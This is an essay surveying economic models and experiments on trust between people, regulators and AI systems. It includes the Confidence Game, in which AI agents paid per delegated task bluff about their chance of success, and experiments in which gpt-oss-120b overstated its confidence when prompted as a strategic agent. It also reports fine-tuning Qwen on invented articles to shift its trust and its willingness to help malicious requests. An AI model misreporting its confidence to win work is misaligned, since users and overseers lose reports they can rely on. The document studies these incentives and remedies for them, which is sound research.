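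Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the language models absorbed real-world distrust of developers and institutions from their training data, but present this as a hypothesis to test. Newer models have replaced the two they used, which already disagreed with each other. The experiment is also a weak test of the evolutionary model, because that model predicts where a population ends up after long imitation, and players in a one-round game have nobody to copy. I take the results as a warning against letting a language model set regulatory policy, which Buscemi and colleagues also advise against, not as evidence about how people or regulators behave.

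### The Two Genie Game

An AI system could do some of a regulator's work by refusing harmful requests, but users may prefer a system that refuses less. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies this competition for users through a story about a village with two wish-granting genies. One is an AI system trained to win its users' approval, which exaggerates how well it has fulfilled their requests. The other, the audited system, scores each possible response, including refusal, by the harm it would do and picks the least harmful.

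The audited system starts with a handicap. It is less useful to the individual user, and people who haven't tried it mistake its caution for stalling. Users talk to each other, though, and each has a threshold for how widespread the audited system must be before she sees both systems as they are. Let *A* be the share of users whose threshold has been passed. With one of Lewis-Sandy's illustrative sets of values, the audited system's perceived advantage is

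0.9 − 0.3(1 − *A*) − (1 − 0.8*A*) = 1.1*A* − 0.4.

The 0.9 is the value users place on avoiding harm to others (1) minus the lost usefulness (0.1). The 0.3 is how much newcomers underrate the audited system. The final bracket is the rival's exaggeration, which starts at 1 and can fall by up to 0.8 through shared experience. The advantage becomes positive once *A* passes 36%. In a community with a median threshold of 0.3, under one of the distributions Lewis-Sandy uses, this happens when about 23% of users have the audited system. Above that share, copying tends to spread the system further, and below it, users tend to drift back to the rival.

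The first main adoption result locates this tipping point and gives conditions under which the audited system is favoured, meaning that it is more likely than its rival to spread from a single user to everyone. The audited system must be at a disadvantage when nobody uses it and at an advantage when everybody does. Its disadvantage at any share of users *X* must also be no larger than its advantage at 1 − *X*. In the example, it trails by 0.06 when 20% of people use it and leads by 0.56 when 80% do.

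The second result is that a community above a certain size will probably use up a finite resource, such as computing power or people's patience, before the audited system reaches the tipping point. Starting from almost no users, the system has to reach that point by luck, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the community. Size here means the number of independent sources of experience, so a million people repeating the same few stories count as a small community.

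Adoption doesn't guarantee that the community benefits, because the audit reduces harm only as measured by its own weights, which may differ from the community's. Suppose the audit counts deceit but not greed, and chooses a response that prevents one unit of harm from deceit but adds two from greed. It records an improvement of 1, while a community that weighs the two equally is worse off by 1. Lewis-Sandy finds that such a system can still take over, but only if it is much more useful to individual users than its rival. In the example community, if the net benefit to others is zero, the required advantage is about 0.8, on the scale where the rival's exaggeration starts at 1.

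Once everyone uses the audited system, nothing in the model corrects a bad audit. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. The community's record of harm grows only through the approval-seeking system's actions, so it never includes harm done by the audited system. And users who only copy each other can't switch when everyone uses the same system.

Lewis-Sandy checked much of the adoption argument in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The proofs establish the upper limit on size and show that the audited system is favoured in a large enough community under the stated conditions. The general theorem still assumes the condition that pairs *X* with 1 − *X*, although Lewis-Sandy used Lean to find when it holds for four families of threshold distribution. Lewis-Sandy only partly checked the step from individual users to the community average, and that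 step relies on an assumption about random errors in users' judgement. Lewis-Sandy's list of checked claims doesn't include the results about bad audits.

Lean also can't verify that people behave as the model assumes. The model assumes that users can tell, at least in hindsight, when a request wasn't really fulfilled. It also assumes that they share their experiences so widely that each user hears about a fair sample of the whole community's experiences. A company whose staff never discuss their chatbots wouldn't meet the second condition.

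### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Modellers choose the payoffs in these models rather than estimating them from data, so a sceptic can object that their choices determine the results. Alalawi and colleagues set the regulator's funding at 4 and the cost of enforcement at 0.5 or 5, and conditional trust succeeds in one case and fails in the other. A policymaker would want to know which case is closer to real AI regulation, but cannot learn this from the model.

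Some conclusions hold for any parameter values. In the model without remedies, a regulator never benefits from enforcing if enforcement has a cost. The cycle under rewards is similarly general. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) proves that two populations with two strategies each, whose payoffs depend only on the other population, never settle at an equilibrium in which both populations keep using both strategies. Developers and regulators are in this position once all users adopt, so adjusting the reward or the penalty can't make them settle at such a mixture.

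But these conclusions depend on which payoffs the modellers include. If a lax regulator would lose its budget after a scandal, or if its staff cared about preventing harm, enforcing the rules could be worthwhile without either remedy.

Song and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the regulation model, drew the payoffs at random. Of a million three-population games, 41% had at least two stable equilibria, compared with 35% of two-population games, so the starting point often decides the outcome. Players in these games meet in pairs, and the payoffs follow a bell curve that isn't based on any market, so the 41% isn't an estimate for AI regulation. The results also depend on which quantities the modeller draws at random. In two-population games, an equilibrium with both strategies present in both populations existed 22% of the time when Song and colleagues drew the payoffs, and 8% of the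 time when they instead drew the coefficients of the replicator equations. They suggest calibrating the payoffs to data in future work.

Alalawi and colleagues concede that their model is simple. It leaves out users who choose among several AI systems, companies that move to escape strict rules, and the race between developers. They defend it as a way to work out what policymakers must assume to expect a form of regulation to succeed, and they call for tests against real-world evidence. This is a fair defence of the conditions they derive, but the simulations still aren't forecasts. A government that relies on users to hold regulators to account assumes that a lax regulator would lose more funding than it saves by not enforcing the rules. The government could check this by finding out what a thorough evaluation costs and how much of the regulator's income depends on users' confidence in it.

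## Confidence reports and the decision to delegate

Before delegating a task, a user can ask an AI agent how likely it is to succeed, instead of only checking its work afterwards. If a coding agent honestly reports a 90% chance of success on one task and 30% on another, the user can avoid many failed attempts. Arghal and colleagues study whether an agent would report honestly if it earned a fee for every task the user handed over.

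Their Confidence Game has two rounds, and each proceeds as follows:

1. The agent sees a task and learns privately whether it has a high chance of success (an easy task) or a low one (a hard task).
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either does the task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pays the agent to attempt it.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she does the task herself, she never learns how the agent would have done.

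Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents choose the report that earns them more in fees over the two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, and the able ones find more tasks easy. The user updates her initial probabilities for honesty and ability as she sees reports and outcomes.

Game theorists call a message like this cheap talk, because sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit anyone to anything. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, such messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry none. A reputation can keep the sender more honest, as it did the developer in the repeated game. In most reputation models, the receiver is unsure of one thing about the sender and sees evidence about it whatever she does. The user in the Confidence Game is unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability,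 and a low report can make the agent look more honest but less able. She also sees how the agent performs only if she delegates.

### When a high report is good enough

Let a completed task be worth *r* to the user, her own effort cost *e* and the agent's fee be *c*. If she does the task herself, she gets *r* − *e*. If she delegates it to an agent with a chance of success *p*, she gets *rp* − *c* on average. Delegation is therefore better when

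*p* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

With a task value of 10, an effort of 6 and a fee of 2, the threshold is 0.6. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A user who knew which tasks were easy would delegate exactly those.

Now suppose that only 20% of agents are honest and that strategic agents always report high confidence. If 50 of 100 tasks are easy for the agent, the user receives high reports on all 50 and on 40 of the 50 hard ones. Her expected success rate after a high report is (50 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3)/90, or 0.63, so she should delegate. If only 40 tasks are easy, she receives high reports on those 40 and on 48 hard ones, the expected success rate falls to 0.57, and she should do every task herself. The honest agents then lose business too, because she cannot tell their high reports from those of strategic agents.

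The break-even point is about 44 easy tasks in 100. If only 40 were easy, at least a third of agents would have to be honest for a high report to be worth acting on.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the second and last round, a strategic agent with a hard task has no future business to protect. It earns the fee if it reports high confidence and nothing if it reports low confidence, so it reports high.

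Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the first round either, even though the agent then has a reputation to protect. Suppose the user believes that all agents report honestly in that round. She then takes a high report as proof that the task is easy. Since even easy tasks fail 10% of the time in the example, she attributes a failure to bad luck. A strategic agent can therefore bluff on a hard task without making her doubt its honesty. It gains by doing so, because an honest low report would cost it the fee and make it look less able, as able agents have fewer hard tasks.

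For the first round, this theorem assumes that the second round doesn't end in an equilibrium that is worse for both players than another available one. Without this assumption, honest first-round reports remain possible if the user might refuse all help after a high report, even though both players would gain from delegation. Even then, the agent is indifferent between the two reports, so it has no incentive to be honest.

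### Overstating and understating

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on whether the user would keep delegating to it after a failure. In the example with 50 easy tasks in 100, suppose that half of all agents find 80% of tasks easy and the other half find 20% easy. If strategic agents always report high, a success raises the expected success rate after the next high report from 0.63 to 0.68, and a failure lowers it to 0.53, so the user stops delegating after one failure.

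A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff and collect the current fee, but it then has a 70% chance of failing and losing the next one. It can instead report low confidence, which convinces the user that it is honest and secures the next fee. Bluffing is better if the agent values the current fee at more than 0.7 times the next one.

If the agent cares more about the future than that, always bluffing is too risky. Never bluffing isn't an equilibrium either, because a bluff would then be safe. In equilibrium the agent plays a mixed strategy, bluffing on about 78% of hard tasks in this example. Making the agent even more patient doesn't reduce this rate and changes only how often the user delegates in the second round after a low report in the first.

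A good reputation encourages bluffing. If more than about 76% of agents were honest, the user would keep delegating after a failure, and strategic agents would bluff on every hard task, no matter how patient they were. Arghal and colleagues find a narrow range of beliefs in which an agent that reports high confidence and is given the task loses the user's trust even if it succeeds. In that range, the agent bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

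A strategic agent may also understate its confidence on an easy task, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones, whatever the fee or the value of the task. In these equilibria, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones.

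### A language model in the agent's role

To see whether a language model would behave this way, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so a false report could not come from poor self-knowledge. It also stated how likely the user thought the agent was to be honest and able, and how much weight the agent should put on each round. The researchers tried 100 combinations of these numbers and collected 20 answers for each kind of task in each combination, 4,000 in all. They calculated the user's responses instead of having a person or second model play the user.

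The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had only a 15% chance of completing. It also reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so it almost never understated its chances. In the 16 combinations where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of the hard tasks.

This restraint came from wrong predictions about the user. In cases where she would always delegate after a high report, the model predicted that she would do so 68% of the time. When its second-round fee was guaranteed whatever it reported, it predicted that it would receive less than half of that fee. When these estimates favoured one report, the model chose that report 95% of the time, so a model that predicted its user better would probably bluff more.

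The 56% bluffing rate comes from a prompt that assigned the model the strategic type, explained that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and asked it to maximise its payoff, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often deployed assistants lie. The rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across five prompts that Arghal and colleagues compare, it ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main results come from the prompt with the lowest rate.

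A second experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, so the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question once without the game and once as the agent in the first round. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Outside the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
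| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but most of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain. The third row is better evidence of a strategic effect. Users rely on confidence to tell likely successes from likely failures, and in the game it separated them only half as well. More than half of the reports in the game were exactly 100%.

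### What bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose by taking the reports in the first experiment at face value. On average, she would lose 68% of the gain from delegation, which is the difference between what she gets with a fully honest agent and what she gets with no agent.

The earlier example shows how such a loss arises. A user who does every task herself gets 10 − 6 = 4 per task. If half the tasks are easy and every agent is honest, she delegates the easy ones for a payoff of 7 each and averages 5.5 overall. If 80% of agents instead report high confidence on every task, her average falls to 4.3, and she loses 80% of the gain from delegating. Knowing about the bluffs doesn't help her, because her best choice is still to delegate when an agent reports high confidence.

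If only 40% of tasks are easy, the user would average 5.2 with honest agents, but she averages 3.76 if she believes agents that bluff. Ignoring the reports would give her 4, recovering 0.24 of the 1.44 lost. She can't recover the other 1.2 by being more suspicious, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need.

In the experiment, destroyed information accounted for 71% of the loss. A user who knew how often the model bluffed, and what share of agents were honest and able, could recover the other 29%. The share due to destroyed information rose from 59% when 10% of agents were honest to 95% when 90% were. Warnings to be sceptical therefore help least when most agents are honest.

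More capable agents reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would benefit from having an agent only if more than 64% of them were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the gain. For these figures, Arghal and colleagues measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round. They also assumed that less able agents behave like able ones, although in a smaller test the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less when the prompt assigned it low ability.

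### What the result depends on

With only two rounds, the agent is certain to bluff in the last. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent the rest of a longer relationship, since the agent always weighs a fee now against its reputation later. But their theorems cover only two rounds, and a longer relationship with no known end might support more honesty, as it does in the repeated game. Honesty would be harder for the user to enforce here, though, because she sees failures rather than bluffs, and honest agents fail too. The model also assumes that she considers only the current task, whereas a more far-sighted user would sometimes delegate just to learn about the agent.

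The game also assumes that the user's starting probabilities are common knowledge. An agent needs them to work out whether it can survive a failure, and gpt-oss-120b misjudged this even when its prompt included the numbers. The exact bluffing rates therefore deserve little confidence. The argument about the last round is more reliable, because the agent needs to know only that a high report makes delegation more likely.

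Wrong starting probabilities can make a shrewd user worse off than a trusting one. If all agents are strategic and more than 73% are able, a user who knows how often they bluff but underestimates how many are able turns away too many able agents.

Real agents may not know their own chances of success. In *MarketBench* (2026), six language models each completed between 75% and 81% of 93 software tasks, but their average stated chance of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was sharply overconfident, while GPT-5.2 was underconfident. Adding a model's record on other tasks to the prompt made its forecasts more useful. So when a confident agent fails, the user must consider honest error as well as bluffing and bad luck.

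Training can reduce honest errors in confidence reports. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, trains a model to state the confidence level closest to its true chance of being correct. Such training wouldn't help with gpt-oss-120b's bluffs in the first experiment, because the model already had the correct number.

### Paying for results and for accuracy

The agent bluffs because it earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. An obvious remedy is to pay by outcome, with a penalty for failure as well as a fee for success. Without the penalty, an agent with a 30% chance of success would still report high confidence, because it would prefer a 30% chance of a fee to no fee.

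Suppose the agent receives 2.4 for a success and pays 1.6 for a failure. Its expected payoff on an easy task is 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 2, the same as the old fee. On a hard task it is 0.3 × 2.4 − 0.7 × 1.6 = −0.4, so the agent prefers that the user do the task herself. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium in both rounds. Both sides must be able to verify the outcome, which is easier for code that must pass tests than for strategic advice.

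Another approach is to pay the agent according to the accuracy of its report. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief. The best-known one, the Brier score, subtracts from the payment the squared difference between the report and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that exaggerates its chance of success by *d* earns *d*² less on average than it would by reporting honestly.

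This protection fails when the report also decides whether the agent gets the work. A small exaggeration can get an agent over the approval threshold for only a tiny penalty. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a user who wants to approve all the good prospects and none of the bad ones creates this problem herself, because any approval rule sharp enough to do so gives agents a reason to exaggerate.

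Their solution is to raise the approval threshold and let agents exaggerate. Suppose the user wants to approve agents with at least a 0.6 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to an agent on the scale of the Brier score. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.2, since 0.2² = 0.04. If the user sets the threshold at 0.8, agents with a true chance between 0.6 and 0.8 report 0.8. Those below 0.6 don't, because they would lose more from the exaggeration than they would gain from approval. The user therefore approves the same agents as she would if all reports were honest. But she has to know what approval is worth to the agent, and if it is worth more than 0.16, even a threshold of 1 won't keep out every agent below 0.6.

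Even a well-chosen confidence threshold leaves some tasks with the user. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that when some tasks exceed what an agent can reliably do, it can meet any two of these conditions but not all three: always choosing the most useful action, reporting its true confidence, and acting without asking permission. An honest agent that chooses the best action will therefore sometimes have to wait for approval, so a developer that rewards its agent for working alone also rewards it for overstating its confidence.

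Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a Brier score as a remedy on language models competing for a limited number of places. When the models were rewarded for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 96% of those eligible crossed the cutoff. Adding the Brier score cut the increase to 0.070, but 52% still crossed.

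The researchers then added random audits of outcomes and a payment that cancelled the benefit of being selected. They also gave the models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With only the tool and the score, reports differed from the models' actual beliefs by an average of 0.325. Cancelling the benefit as well reduced the difference to 0.007. A fuller version also charged each agent for the value lost by those it displaced. The difference was then 0.014, but cutoff crossings fell further, from 2.1% to 0.8%.

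The audits cover both selected and unselected agents, which would fill a gap in the Confidence Game, where the user learns nothing about tasks she keeps. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) also treat feedback as part of the design in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*. In their pilot with 180 people, feedback after every item and a score for the user's own decisions roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. But the AI system reported uncertainty in a fixed way, so the pilot doesn't show whether feedback would make a strategic agent more honest.

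Cancelling the benefit of selection works only if the platform knows how large that benefit is. Zhou and colleagues note that leaving even a small part of it uncancelled can make exaggeration worthwhile near the cutoff. A developer that also gains unknown amounts from user data or future subscriptions would still have a reason to build an agent that overstates its chances.

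## Trust measured in experiments

The user in the adoption game declines because she expects the developer to take advantage of her. People who face a similar choice in laboratory experiments with real money usually take the risk. The standard experiment is the investment game, or Trust Game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Researchers have since run it with AI systems in one or both roles.

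### The investment game

Two strangers in separate rooms each start with $10 and play the game once. The sender decides how much to pass to the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. Nobody can connect a decision with the person who made it, so the receiver doesn't have to protect a reputation or fear punishment.

A receiver who cares only about money keeps everything he is sent, so a sender who knows this sends nothing, and both leave with $10. If she had sent all $10 and he had returned half of the resulting $30, she would have left with $15 and he with $25.

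According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the experiment, only two of the 32 senders sent nothing, five sent the whole $10, and the average sent was $5.16. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) puts the average return at $4.66, so senders lost an average of 50 cents. Returns varied widely. Of the 28 receivers whose partners sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent.

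Another 28 pairs read a summary of these results before they played. Senders gave slightly more this time, $5.36 on average, even though the summary showed how many receivers had kept the money. Receivers returned an average of $6.46. The increase in the amount sent was not statistically significant, and the evidence for the increase in returns is weak.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) later pooled 162 repetitions of the experiment with more than 23,000 participants. Receivers returned an average of 37% of the tripled money, the figure Yan and colleagues use as their human benchmark. A sender breaks even when the receiver returns a third of the tripled money, so at the average rate, sending $10 brings back about $11.16.

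These results don't refute backward induction, because the selfish prediction assumes common knowledge that both players care only about money. Many receivers evidently also care about something else, such as fairness. Suppose a sender believes that some receivers split the tripled money evenly and the rest keep it all. She can expect to gain by sending if she thinks more than two thirds of receivers split it. Senders do seem to act on such beliefs. When Croson and Buchan ran the game with students in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, only three of 92 senders sent nothing, and those who expected more back sent more.

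### People playing with an AI system

Some experimenters replaced the human receiver with a simulated one long before chatbots were common. The pooled data in *Trust games* show that people send less to a simulated receiver. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether people send more to an AI system that seems more human. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

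Participants first chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects. They all knew it was an AI system, but they met one of four versions of it. The researchers varied two features:

- *Design.* One form had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. The other had a robot emoji and replied quickly and neutrally.
- *Sociability.* One form was warm and asked follow-up questions. The other kept to facts and the task.

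Each participant then received 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the AI system. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the system chose how many to return. They told participants that the system would try to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally should have kept all 100, because the selfish receiver in the theory returns nothing.

Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale of human likeness, but they entrusted almost the same number of points to each. The difference was 0.2% of a standard deviation, and further tests ruled out an effect of 20% or more. Stated trust did not rise overall either. However, participants sent more messages to the most humanlike version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

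Humanlike design raised stated trust in Brazil, but in Japan the version with a humanlike design and a factual tone lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 40% of a standard deviation or larger.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that transfers did not change because humanlike design left people's views of the chatbot's competence and goals unchanged. Competence is an odd explanation, since an AI system needs no skill to hand points back. Goals fit better, because the instructions had told everyone that the system would act in its own interest, which may have outweighed a friendly tone. A chatbot that gives medical advice comes with no such warning, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of humanlike design there.

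### Language models as senders and receivers

Yan and colleagues measured how much 20 language models expect a receiver to return. The prompt shows a model five past exchanges, in which senders gave $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and the model predicts what share the next receiver will give back. A program then generates five new exchanges from that prediction for a fresh prompt. After 30 rounds, the original exchanges no longer influence the predictions, which reflect the model's prior expectation.

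For example, suppose a model's prior expectation is a return of 37%, with the same weight as 25 observed dollars. The five exchanges contain $75 after tripling, so the observed return gets three quarters of the weight in each prediction and the prior expectation gets one quarter. If the return in the first exchanges is 90%, the first prediction is about 77%, and the tenth is about 40%.

GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to what people return. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions of some models, including Qwen2.5-72B, had two separate peaks, as if the models were switching between a generous receiver and a selfish one. When GPT-4.1 played the receiver, its own predictions matched its returns slightly better than the human data did, with a typical error of 0.119 instead of 0.127.

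The return GPT-4.1 predicted also depended on how the sender was described. It predicted a return of about 18% for a sender described as neither kind nor able, 20% for one who was only able, 35% for one who was only kind, and 45% for one who was both.

A model's opinion of people can come from its training data. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. One set described users who mostly want to help others, and another described users who mostly want to exploit others, with the same tasks and settings in both. Each copy then played a trust game in which it could send up to $10 to a partner. The table shows the average amount each copy sent after seeing ten of its partner's past exchanges.

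| Partner and record | Copy trained on helpful users | Copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous record | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The second copy's distrust was specific to people, especially users of AI assistants. It was still willing to take risks, and sent plenty to a random device with the same record as the person it refused. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training on exploitative users reduced transfers to strangers from $2.30 to $1.10, while training on helpful users raised them to $3.40. But the OLMo copy trained on helpful users also sent more to the device, so the pattern was less specific to people.

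Neither copy of Qwen handled the evidence well. Both sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges, but the first copy sent $4.30 after ten, even though more evidence of exploitation should not make a partner look safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating generosity as a sign of good judgement.

The training also affected how the model handled ordinary requests. The copy trained on exploitative users inferred bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. Yet it helped with malicious requests more often than the original model did.

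### Stated trust and actual choices

If a company choosing a model for a team of AI agents asks it how much it trusts its partners, the answer may not predict what the model does. In the experiment of Kumar and colleagues, both copies of Qwen predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent $10 to an AI-assistant user with a generous record. A player that believed this and cared only about its average winnings would send everything. One copy sent $8.60 and the other $3.70, so different forecasts can't explain the gap.

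Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found a similar mismatch in models that play human characters. They asked three open-weight models how traits such as age or openness to experience would affect the amount a person sends, then had the models play 50 characters with those traits. All three correctly predicted which levels of openness would go with larger transfers. But when they forecast dollar amounts, the share of variation explained by openness was off by about 55 percentage points. Adding the rules of the game to the question didn't make the models' beliefs more consistent with their choices.

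Different measures of trust can move in opposite directions. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of making one copy of a model trust another, such as a few rounds of friendly conversation or an instruction that described a long collaboration. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games and by how easily the second copy could change the first one's answers. Across the ways of building trust, one kind of measure had little correlation with another, or even a strongly negative one.

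The persuasion test produced the most worrying result for deployment. Every attempt used the same arguments, yet the models changed their answers more often after any trust-building method. DeepSeek-V3 became much easier to persuade after friendly conversation, although the same treatment made it invest less when the sums were large. A developer who looked only at the investments would have concluded that the model had become more cautious.

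### Paying to verify a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust as reduced checking, as in the repeated user-developer game, but with language models in place of simulated populations. Four agents must escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the others, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In every round, an agent has three options:

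- *Pass* and do nothing.
- *Verify* a puzzle by paying one of its four coins to see it and solve it.
- *Volunteer* a password. If it is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and dead agents score nothing. Three agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, called D, follows a script that determines in which games its answer is wrong. The others can infer an error only from conflicting endorsements or the death of a volunteer.

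Some models are cautious with everyone, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
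| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's number of checks hardly changed, and Chen is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant.

Much of this drop had little to do with D. GPT-5.1 made about 2.4 fewer checks per game, but only about 0.14 of that reduction was in checks on D's puzzle, which it had seldom checked anyway. The rest was in checks on copies of itself. The models may have learned that the whole team was reliable, or that quick decisions score well in this game. Chen argues against the second explanation by pointing out that checks depended on D's record. This argument works well for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all checked more if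 D failed in the first game, but Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game whether or not D failed then.

A failure in the first game prevents trust from forming, so it can't show how established trust breaks. To test that, Chen had D answer correctly in three games, wrongly in the next two and correctly in the remaining six. Opus then averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87. Both checked more often than with a reliable D but much less often than the versions without memory.

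The models also differed in which teammates they checked most. After D's failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter, the share expected from choosing puzzles at random, even though D was the only teammate who had made a mistake.

Trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown. Checks on D declined once it was reliable again, but for most models they did not fall to the level for a teammate with a clean record within eleven games. The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but 24% when D failed in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%.

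Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion far longer than scattered ones, but the timing of failures only changed which teammate Sonnet and Opus checked and had almost no effect on how much they checked the team overall. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game when failures were clustered and 2.11 when they were scattered, while Opus made 2.23 and 2.27.

### The cost of indecision

GPT-5.1 scored highest on every schedule of failures, from 3.80 coins per game with a reliable D to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. In games with an unreliable D, Gemini's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen takes this as evidence that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible wouldn't make them safe.

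The rules of this game strongly favour quick decisions, though. Suppose an agent has all four coins and three living teammates, none of whom will volunteer this round. If it volunteers a password with probability *p* of being right, it expects to score 4*p*. If it checks a puzzle first, it keeps three coins but has a one in four chance of dying before the next round, so it expects at most 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Volunteering is therefore better whenever *p* is above about 56%. If nobody died in rounds without a volunteer, a conclusive check would be worth 3, and the threshold would rise to 75%. An agent that might delete a customer's database should require far more certainty than either threshold.

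A high score did not require trust either. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checks less than Opus and Sonnet did, but it outscored both when D was reliable because it checked little to begin with. Below first place, the ranking changed with D's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, scoring 3.79 coins, but fell to 1.86 when D failed in games one and five. Sonnet scored 3.08 with a reliable D and fell only to 2.70 when D failed.

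The samples are small. Chen ran each model five times with a reliable D and ten times on each schedule of failures, compared with at least 50 separate games for each memoryless version. The differences between models therefore describe only these six releases, and larger samples could change the order of the middle-ranked models. The large reductions in checking are better supported, since their confidence intervals exclude zero.

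### From the laboratory to deployment

The amount someone sends in the investment game reflects more than trust. A sender may like taking risks or want the other person to have some money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) points out that senders lost money on average in many early studies, so people who saw the game purely as an investment would have repeatedly made bad investments.

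Researchers can measure generosity separately with a dictator game, in which the receiver can't return anything. If someone sends $6 in the investment game and $4 in the dictator game, only the extra $2 is sent in the hope of a return. When Kumar and colleagues removed the possibility of a return, the copy of Qwen trained on helpful users still gave more on average to users of AI assistants than the other copy did, so part of the difference between the copies was generosity. The random device helps separate out risk aversion in a similar way, since a player that avoids risk should avoid it there too.

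The stakes in these experiments are low, and for language models they are imaginary. Buyl and colleagues raised the budget in the prompt from $10 to $100,000. Without any trust-building, Gemini 2.0's average investment fell from 58% of the budget to 33% and GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 71%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 75%. A company shouldn't infer from a $10 game, or from an imaginary $100,000 one, how an agent would handle a purchasing budget.

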